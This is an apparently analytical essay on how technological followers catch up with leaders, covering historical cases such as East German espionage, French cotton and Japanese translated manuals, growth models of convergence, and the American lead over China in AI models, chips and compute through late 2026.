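Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of East German espionage on productivity in West Germany, whose companies hardly competed with East German ones. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied American companies, whose foreign rivals often sell to the same customers. They examined 164 publicly known cases from 1995 to 2024, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and its spending on research and development were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Failed attempts had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the losses occurred because spies picked companies that were already about to decline.

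A 40% fall is surprisingly large for the loss of some trade secrets. Companies and prosecutors may be more likely to publicize a case when the damage is serious, so the figure may not apply to every theft. But it suggests that espionage can shrink a lead by slowing the leader as well as by speeding up the follower.

The follower may also gain less than the leader loses. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained world market share as a result. Chinese companies might have gained in their home market instead, which export figures would not show. The evidence on whole industries is weaker than that on companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spies had failed.

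### Napoleon's blockade and French cotton

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies and France about 900, although the two countries' cotton industries had been similar in the middle of the century. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Some still got through, but traders had to use longer routes. British yarn had to reach northern France through Germany or southern Europe, which made it much more expensive there. Routes to southern France hardly changed.

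In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) reconstructed these routes from 20 years of ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and took the number of mechanised spindles in each French department from handwritten industrial surveys. Departments where trade with Britain became more expensive built more spinning capacity. The predicted difference between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of cost increases was about as large as the average department's total capacity at the end of the blockade.

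The effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The survival of old machines cannot explain this, because a jenny lasted only about ten years. Juhász suggests that spinning firms became more productive by learning from experience and from each other. The published version, Juhász (2018), found that these regions also had higher industrial output per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

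However, French spinners had not caught up with British ones. Pseudoerasmus (2016) quotes a historical account of French cotton in the late 1850s in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a blog post on the limits of Juhász's result. Output per worker in French spinning was about 40% of the British level, and roughly equal to Britain's own level in 1830. French cotton goods cost about 25% more than British ones even though French wages were over a third lower. The blockade seems to have helped France create a large cotton industry, but that industry was still nearly 30 years behind Britain's.

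France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the regional comparison does not show that French mills could have survived open competition. French cotton exports grew relative to Britain's, which is some evidence that at least a few mills could have. Part of the north's gain may have come at the expense of the south, where spinning later declined. If so, the figures exaggerate the benefit to France as a whole.

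The effect of a leader's restrictions depends on what it withholds. Withholding finished goods protects the follower's manufacturers from competition, while withholding machines and skilled workers makes it harder for them to supply their market. Britain restricted machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers but tried hard to keep selling yarn, and Napoleon helped British spinners' future competitors by obstructing those sales. Controls on AI chips have both effects, because chips are finished goods that rival chipmakers compete with and tools that rival AI developers use.

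Protection helped France partly because it already had a cotton industry, drawings of the machines, and some English and Irish engineers. Other continental countries still had much smaller spinning industries in 1850. Juhász warned against applying the result to modern trade policy (American Economic Association, 2017). Multinational companies can now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so a follower may not need protection to learn. The argument also does not apply to industries already at the frontier, such as American steel.

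### Translated manuals in Japan

Japan's first cotton mill opened in 1867, 11 years after the local lord hired the adviser who set it up. The adviser had to learn from an English book he could not read, and translating it into Dutch, which he could read, took a year. Most people outside Western Europe had the same problem. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025).

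Japanese translators had no words for most of the machines, so the government published dictionaries of standard terms made from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. It also employed at least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japan's national library had 706 Japanese technical books from before 1880 and 2,823 by 1890, more than had existed in German 20 years earlier. Manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of Japanese exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896.

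To test whether the books caused the boom, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn from British technology. They calculated the cosine similarity between the word frequencies in English manuals for the industry and those in British patents from 1780 to 1852. The score is 0 if the texts share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, and spices scored less than 0.01. The measure does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so it avoids the problem that the government may have favoured promising industries.

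Between the early 1880s and 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher on this scale, often from a very low base, and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The timing supports the explanation. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn than in the others, and the relationship became clearly positive only in the 1890s. By then Japan had been open to trade for more than 30 years, so trade alone is unlikely to explain the relationship.

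The international comparison is less clear. In countries without many technical books in their own language, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn. In countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, the estimates imply almost no relationship (less than one point a year, compared with 12 in Japan). Juhász and colleagues argue that Japan had more to learn because it industrialised late. That is plausible, but the strongest evidence still comes from a single country.

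Japan also changed in other ways at about the same time. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 58% in 1879 to 91% in 1890, and the curriculum emphasized science. The government sent students abroad and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers for a total of about 9,500 person-years of work. It could afford all this because a new land tax helped it raise about eight times as much revenue per person as China did. Japan gained the new books, people who could read them and engineers who could explain them within about 20 years, so the study cannot really separate their effects. The manuals would surely have had much less effect without the schools.

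China's later experience shows that technical books alone are not enough to raise incomes. China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian. But income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, including the Great Leap Forward.

### Soviet plants in China and American training in Italy

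Some Chinese factories did benefit from foreign help in those years. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2021), the economists Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li studied the large industrial plants that the Soviet Union agreed to help China build in the 1950s. Some plants received Soviet machinery and training, and others received only the machinery. Chinese engineers had to finish the rest without Soviet help because of delays and the break between the two governments. Juhász and colleagues cite Giorcelli and Li's finding that firms with direct Soviet technical support outperformed firms without it.

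The plants that received both machinery and training performed much better than the ones China finished alone, and the advantage lasted, while the plants that received only machinery soon lost theirs. The comparison is valid only if the delays were more or less accidental, and badly managed projects may have been more likely to run late. The government may also have kept giving its Soviet-built plants better supplies and staff, so some of the lasting difference may not be due to the training.

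Giorcelli found a similar pattern in Italy, in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). As part of the Marshall Plan, the American government brought Italian managers to train at American companies, and helped some firms obtain modern American machines. An unexpected budget cut then excluded many firms that had been eligible. Compared with these, the firms whose managers had trained in America had higher sales, employment and productivity, and the difference was still growing 15 years later. The machines also helped, but for a much shorter time, and firms that received both gained more.

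The Italian comparison is probably the more reliable of the two, because the firms had no control over the American budget. But firms had to apply, so the results come from managers who were keen to learn. These managers also already ran manufacturing businesses in a market economy with growing demand, and the same training might have done little for a firm without customers.

### Comparing the effects

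Training produced more lasting gains than machines in both China and Italy. The other channels are much harder to rank because the studies measure different things in very different countries. Japan and East Germany can be roughly compared on productivity. Two Japanese industries one standard deviation apart differed in productivity growth by 1.2 points a year, which adds up to a gap of about 43% over 30 years. The gap between two East German sectors, one with many more stolen reports than the other, would have levelled off at around 10%. Japan probably gained more because its government taught a large part of the workforce to use foreign methods, although the country also had more old technology to adopt.

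The follower's existing skills mattered in nearly every case. East German engineers made good use of reports only in sectors where they were not far behind, and France could expand its spinning industry because it already had one. Japan is a partial exception because it had few people with modern technical training in 1870, but its government spent two decades creating the skills that the manuals required.

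A serious drawback of foreign training for a rival is that the leader can stop it, as the Soviet Union did in China in 1960. East Germany's espionage was less effective than such training, but its spies kept sending reports throughout the Western embargo.

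## Growth theory and cross-country tests of catch-up

Between 1913 and 1979 Norway's income per person rose from 47% of the American level to 79%, while Argentina's fell from 59% to 38%, according to estimates in De Long (1988), *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* Both countries started well behind the United States and could use methods that American firms had already worked out, so a theory of catch-up has to explain why Norway gained ground and Argentina lost it.

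### Advantages of backwardness

Alexander Gerschenkron, a Russian-born economic historian at Harvard, argued in the 1950s that latecomers have an advantage. They can import the newest machines and skip the steps that led to them, and the further behind they are, the more there is to import. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, accepted that Germany had broadly followed England's pattern of development, but thought that latecomers industrialised in different ways. Early English factories were cheap enough for their owners to build from savings. German firms needed far more capital at once, and large banks supplied it. Russian banks were too weak to do this, so the state raised the money through taxes. In Gerschenkron's view, the more backward the country, the more coercion its industrialisation involved. The Soviet nuclear programme, which used prisoners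 and equipment stripped from factories, fits this pattern.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains the follower's advantage by the age of its equipment. Suppose the best machines improve by 2% a year and every factory replaces its machines after 20 years. The leader's new machines are then 49% more productive than the ones they replace. The follower's old machines were already 20 years out of date when it bought them, so buying the best machines now raises its productivity by 121%. It can make this gain only once, so its growth slows as it catches up.

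Most poor countries have not caught up with rich ones. Abramovitz thought that whatever had held them back before usually still did. He called what they lacked "social capability", which includes education, experience of running large organisations, and banks and markets that can finance them. A country has the most potential for fast growth when it has backward technology but strong social capability, as Western Europe and Japan did after 1945. Even then, it needs open trade, steady investment and workers who can move to new industries.

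Abramovitz admitted that nobody knows quite what social capability is or how to measure it. This weakens the idea, because one can always say afterwards that a country that failed to catch up must have lacked social capability.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

Education is the easiest part of social capability to measure, and Nelson and Phelps had already put it into an equation in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They had managers and farmers in mind, and noted that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier. Economists later applied the equation to countries.

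Let T be the level of technology at the frontier, which grows at rate g, and let A be the follower's level. The follower absorbs the difference between them at a rate f, its speed of absorption, which rises with education. A therefore increases by f(T − A) a year, and dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate:

growth of A = f(T/A − 1)

A follower that is far behind has a large T/A, so it grows faster than the frontier and the gap narrows. Its growth then slows, and the gap stops changing when both are growing at the same rate, f(T/A − 1) = g. Rearranging gives the long-run gap:

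T/A = 1 + g/f

A follower that starts closer than the long-run gap will slip back to it. The follower never catches up completely unless the frontier stops moving. An advantage of a factor R corresponds to a lag of ln(R)/g years, so the lag settles at ln(1 + g/f)/g years.

| Frontier growth (g) | Speed of absorption (f) | Leader's advantage (T/A) | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.4 | 17 years |
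| 20% | 5% | 5 | 8 years |
| 20% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 years |

The first row is roughly realistic for a rich follower. Western Europe's income per person was 68% of the American level in 1973, an American-to-European ratio of about 1.5.

In the second row, the frontier moves ten times as fast and the follower is no better at absorbing it. The lag halves because a wider gap gives the follower more to absorb each year, so it eventually grows at 20% too. But eight years at the new speed produces far more progress than 17 years at the old one, so the ratio measuring the leader's advantage rises from 1.4 to 5. Faster progress can therefore shorten a lead in time while widening it in capability. Most of the change would come quickly. Five years after the speed-up, the ratio would already be 2.9 and the lag about eight years.

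In the third row, absorption speeds up as much as the frontier does, so the leader's advantage does not change. The long-run ratio depends only on g/f, so the effect of faster progress on the lead depends on whether whatever causes that progress also speeds up copying.

### Two other assumptions about absorption

These results depend on how absorption works. Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model with a fixed lag. With a lag of 17 years, raising g to 20% would give the leader an advantage of about 29 instead of 5. They found this model unsatisfactory because followers have more reason to hurry when new techniques are more profitable.

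Coefficient Giving's essay on catch-up growth, first published on the blog ChatGDP, makes a similar assumption about AI, with a lag of 10 years in its central scenario. In its model, a task is automated once machines cost less than workers. If machines cost ten times more relative to workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country automates about ten years later. If the cost halved every year, the lag would be just over three years. A fixed lag is therefore probably too pessimistic if AI makes machines cheaper much faster than before.

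The Nelson–Phelps equation may be too optimistic, because it puts no limit on how fast a backward country can absorb technology. Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel studied a version in which the follower grows at f(1 − A/T), which can never exceed f. With g at 2% and f at 5%, the gap settles at about 1.7, not very different from before. But with g at 20% and f at 5%, the gap widens without limit. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) reaches a similar result with a model in which technology flows in from abroad but a country has to build up its own skills. Depending on its policies and starting point, the country either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates.

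The two equations give nearly the same results when the gap is small, so it is hard to tell which is right from past contests between fairly equal rivals. They give completely different results if the frontier suddenly speeds up. The East German evidence slightly favours the limit, because stolen reports did little for the industries that were furthest behind.

Neither equation includes the follower's own research, so neither can explain overtaking. Both also apply only if the follower has access to the leader's technology, which secrecy or export controls may prevent.

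### Baumol's sixteen countries

Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, found strong evidence of catch-up in 16 industrial countries. In 1870 output per hour in Australia, the leader, was about eight times Japan's. By 1979 the United States led and Japan was still last, but the ratio was only about two. By Baumol's estimate, a country that started half as productive as another grew about half a percentage point a year faster, which would leave it only about 12% behind by 1979. Starting productivity explained 88% of the variation in growth, so government policy seemed to matter little.

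De Long pointed out that the choice of countries nearly guaranteed this result. The data came from Maddison, who had chosen countries that had become rich, so a country that was prosperous in 1870 and then fell behind could not be in the sample.

De Long instead chose countries that looked promising in 1870, meaning those at least as rich as Finland. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. Investors at the time also thought several of these had good prospects, since Argentina, Chile and New Zealand were among the ten largest recipients of British and French capital per person. By 1979, the spread of incomes had fallen by about two thirds among Maddison's 16 countries but was as wide as in 1870 among De Long's 22.

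Errors in the old data also exaggerate catch-up. If historians underestimate a country's income in 1870, they will overestimate both how far behind it started and how fast it has grown since. When De Long allowed for errors of a plausible size, he found no relationship between income in 1870 and later growth. Baumol accepted the basic criticism, and had already reported no sign of convergence across 72 countries after 1950. However, the data end in 1979, so they leave out Ireland's dramatic catch-up since then.

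Histories of great-power rivalry have the same bias, because they leave out countries like Argentina that never grew strong enough to challenge the leader.

### Two per cent a year

Economists next asked whether each country approaches its own long-run path, which depends on things like schooling, investment and government. Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that countries close about 2% of the gap to that path each year, and that American states approach each other at a similar rate. At that speed, half of a gap, measured in logarithms, closes in about 35 years. A country at half its long-run level would reach 71% of it after 35 years and 84% after 70.

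Conditional convergence, in which each country approaches its own growth path, is compatible with a permanent gap because that path may be far below the leader's. De Long later noted that researchers were puzzled to find conditional convergence alongside growing gaps between countries.

The rate is also slower than the Nelson–Phelps model implies. In that model, a follower near its long-run gap closes the remaining difference at a rate of f + g, or 7% a year in the first row of the table. Actual convergence is slower perhaps partly because countries have to build roads, factories and schools as well as absorb technology. The estimate may also be too low, because economists can't measure everything that keeps a country poor, so a country that has already reached its low long-run level looks like one that is converging very slowly. In 1996, Francesco Caselli and colleagues allowed for lasting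 differences between countries and found a rate of about 10% a year.

### Did poor countries start catching up?

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, retested whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones, whatever their policies. From 1985 to 1995 poor countries grew more slowly, and income gaps widened by 0.5% a year. Convergence began around 2000, and from 2005 to 2015 the gaps narrowed by 0.7% a year. Growth sped up in poorer countries and slowed in the richest quarter. Policies, schooling and institutions had also become more alike, and some no longer predicted growth. Countries with substantially better scores for political rights in 1985 grew on average 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade, but by 2005 the difference was negligible.

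Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, found no major shift in convergence after adjusting for lasting differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues replied that this adjustment removes the differences that a study of convergence should measure. Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. The unadjusted figures are the right ones for judging whether gaps between countries are narrowing, but they are a poor guide to why.

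It is less clear that the change has lasted. Kremer and colleagues themselves warned that it could be temporary. Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021) were more confident in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, and dated the start of slow catch-up to the mid-1990s. They seem to have come to doubt this by January 2026, when they published *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. Convergence in manufacturing is also disputed. Dani Rodrik found in 2013 that manufacturing productivity converged fairly strongly even in poor countries, but Herrendorf and colleagues (2026) have reopened the question in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*.

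Even if the convergence is real, at 0.7% a year the average follower would take about a century to close half of its gap with the leader, which is too slow to threaten the leader's position. China closed its gap in output per person with the United States much faster, at roughly 2.5% a year between 1998 and 2025.

### How a follower can overtake

Catch-up alone cannot explain why the United States passed Britain or why it then stayed ahead for so long. Abramovitz found that the other 15 countries in Maddison's data converged on one another between 1870 and 1979 but, on average, did not narrow the gap with the United States. He argued that the most profitable new methods before 1929 saved labour by using large factories and plenty of raw materials. These methods suited a huge country with abundant land and minerals, and followers without those advantages could not fully use what they copied.

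Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offer a theory of how leading countries lose their position. Most of the time, workers get better at an existing technology through practice. The leader produces the most, so its workers learn the most and its lead grows. Occasionally a new technology appears that will eventually be better than the old one, but at first is less productive than the old one is in experienced hands. In an invented example, British workers earn twice as much as American workers and are very good with the old machines.

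| | Yards of cloth per worker | Wage | Labour cost per 100 yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old machines | 100 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Britain, new machines | 60 | 2 | 3.3 |
| America, old machines | 25 | 1 | 4.0 |
| America, new machines | 60 | 1 | 1.7 |

British firms sensibly keep the old machines. American firms can't compete using the old machines, but they can using the new ones, so they adopt them and start learning. If the new machines eventually let a practised worker make 200 yards, America takes the lead.

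British firms would not switch early even if they foresaw this. Brezis and colleagues assume that practical knowledge spreads among all the firms in a country, so each firm would rather let others pay for the learning. A far-sighted government could subsidise the switch. The theory also requires that wages differ greatly and that old skills are of little use with the new technology.

The Dutch fit this account fairly well. In 1700 their income per person was about 50% higher than Britain's, and they were too successful in shipping and banking to be interested in spinning cotton. By 1820 Britain was ahead. Japan's success in memory chips also fits in part, since each new generation of chip made experience with the last one less valuable. The American case fits badly because labour was expensive there in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be about to overtake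 the United States, but it did not.

### Invention and widespread use

Jeffrey Ding's explanation for Japan's experience, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is that leadership depends less on inventing a new technology, or dominating the industry that makes it, than on spreading it through the whole economy. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. Spreading them takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

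In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands through the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation, and that historians pay too much attention to cotton. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, explains that Japan led in chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies in every industry were better at using computers, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

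A simple calculation supports Ding's argument. Suppose a technology raises the output of any firm that uses it by half. If a fifth of the leader's firms use it after ten years, the leader's total output is 10% higher. If a follower gets the technology two years later but half of its firms use it by that same ten-year point, its total output is 25% higher.

The historical evidence is weaker, because there have been only a few industrial revolutions and the winners had other advantages, such as America's size and resources. Japan's growth slowed after a property crash in the early 1990s, shortly before its workforce began to shrink, so it might have fallen behind even with more software engineers.

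Ding's argument is also about productivity, and some technologies matter without spreading widely. In 1945, the United States needed only a few bombs and aircraft to use its nuclear monopoly. Ding expects AI to resemble electricity, and thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread it. The comparison with electricity may well be right for most uses of AI, but an AI system that could design weapons or better AI systems might change the balance of power while most firms were still learning to use AI.

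## The American lead over China in AI, as measured in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on the market. The gap in computing capacity was far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

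### Estimates of the lag in months

On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The lag fell sharply in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 scored 139 on the index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months old and scored 137, and o1, which was one month old and scored 143. The lag had grown again by the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

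The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

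Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison between the two countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

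The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for ties. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated it many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, so a model that is probably worse can count as level. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months. The tie rule probably explains most of the mismatch between the four-month lag and the 8-point gap, which corresponds to nearly seven months.

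| Date | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 | 14 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 |
| December 2025 | best Chinese model | more than 8 |
| January–May 2026 | best open-weight models | 4–6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |

The lag was clearly shorter in 2026 than in mid-2024, but no shorter than when R1 came out. The changes since R1 are hard to interpret, because the estimates use different tests and the lag grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla put the lag for open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at three to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation of its report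 in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

### Why some gaps look like 3%

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7%. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% and also called it a record low. These figures can't all be on the same scale, because Stanford's 2.7% came before June and was below Bloomberg's record low of 6%.

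CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much a percentage depends on the choice of tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench) | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
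| Building attacks on a web browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21% | 41% | 57% |

GLM-5.2's average score is about 3% below GPT-5.5's on the first two tests and 47% below it on the last two. The best models now all get nearly everything right on the easy tests, so an average that includes many such tests will make the gap look small.

Results on public tests probably make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is, because developers can train their models on the questions. They cannot have done so with PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. But on its own uncontaminated test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

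The gap also varies between skills. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

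Two months later, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be a safe six months behind in areas such as hacking. But the committee's own example implies a lag of about five months, which is close to six. The larger change was that a model that far behind the frontier could now do more harm.

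### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Nearly all of these estimates use models that the public can buy or download. Edwards and Emberson warn that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 57% on ExploitBench when GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but a comparison of generally released models would have left it out.

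Chinese developers also have unreleased models, so the size of the bias depends on the difference between the two countries' release delays. If American companies typically finished a model four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies one month before, a measured lag of six months would be a true lag of nine. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the bias could reverse, and outsiders could underestimate Chinese progress.

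### How much is six months worth?

At 14 points a year, a six-month lag is about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by that much at the end of 2025. CAISI had rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out that November. According to Epoch AI, a gap of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The same delay looks larger on a measure that grows exponentially. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can manage tasks only about a third as long, compared with more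 than half as long at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025.

### Chips, investment and customers

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow to nine times by 2028. Together, these differences give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computing as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei could get as much memory as Nvidia in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing.

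The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is similarly pessimistic about Huawei, calculating that even a hundredfold increase in the company's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years. Chinese chip factories are also about five years behind Taiwan's.

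These comparisons exaggerate the difference in the computing power AI developers can use, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent others abroad. How much they rent is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that cloud companies do not publish the figure, if they track it at all.

Computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly it can train the next one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. Chinese models still trailed that year by Epoch AI's measure, and the United States has so far kept its computing advantage.

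A White House paper on a possible second "Great Divergence" between countries, like the one industrialisation caused, compares them by AI investment and adoption as well as model quality. The United States is far ahead of China in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global. This comparison leaves out state support, though, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers cover heavy losses with state funds and subsidised computing.

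The committee found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They can cost as little as a seventeenth as much, according to Huxiu's translation. This wins customers for Chinese developers, but it also helps American companies use AI more widely, which might even benefit the United States if Ding is right that the spread of a technology matters most.

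### How Chinese developers keep up

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese developer catching up quickly. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced such models four months earlier but had revealed little about how it trained them. DeepSeek published both its method and the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can use to run a copy. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. The open weights also let other Chinese companies build on DeepSeek's work instead of repeating it. Gul describes dozens of strong Chinese developers, so holding back one of them would not slow the country for long.

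Chinese developers have also needed much less computing than the chip gap might suggest. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on the index, two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same month. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computing as training Qwen3. Grok 4 is probably not typical of American models, because the estimate for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 is only about 14 times Qwen3's. The estimates for both American models are speculative.

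Part of the saving probably comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights and avoids much of the trial and error that produced them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

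The committee thinks much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can retrain the Chinese models without the American answers. A distilled model mainly learns what its developer thought to ask about, and it can learn little about hacking from a model that refuses to help with it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. As with the Soviet copies of IBM computers, developers also have to wait until the leader has released something to copy.

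Companies can also hire people who know a rival's methods, or steal documents. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a frontier model's weights would help a rival much more. A factory needs manufacturing skill to build an engine from stolen drawings, but a company with stolen weights would have the leader's ability at once and would keep up until the leader's next model. Running the model on a large scale would still take chips, and improving it would take researchers who understood it.

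### New restrictions in late 2026

For years the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies fairly free to rent the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of rented computing in overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made their models harder to distil. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* presents the two changes as a sudden threat to methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

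Two companies already seem to be affected. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The sources are unnamed, and a company behind schedule has a reason to blame outside causes. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and says it matches models about three or four times its size.

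A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are six months behind the frontier on the day they come out. With a release every six months, its best model is between six and 12 months behind, or nine on average. With a release every 12 months, the average rises by three months to 12 months, a difference of about 3.5 points. The national lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released models in between, but the rule affects them too.

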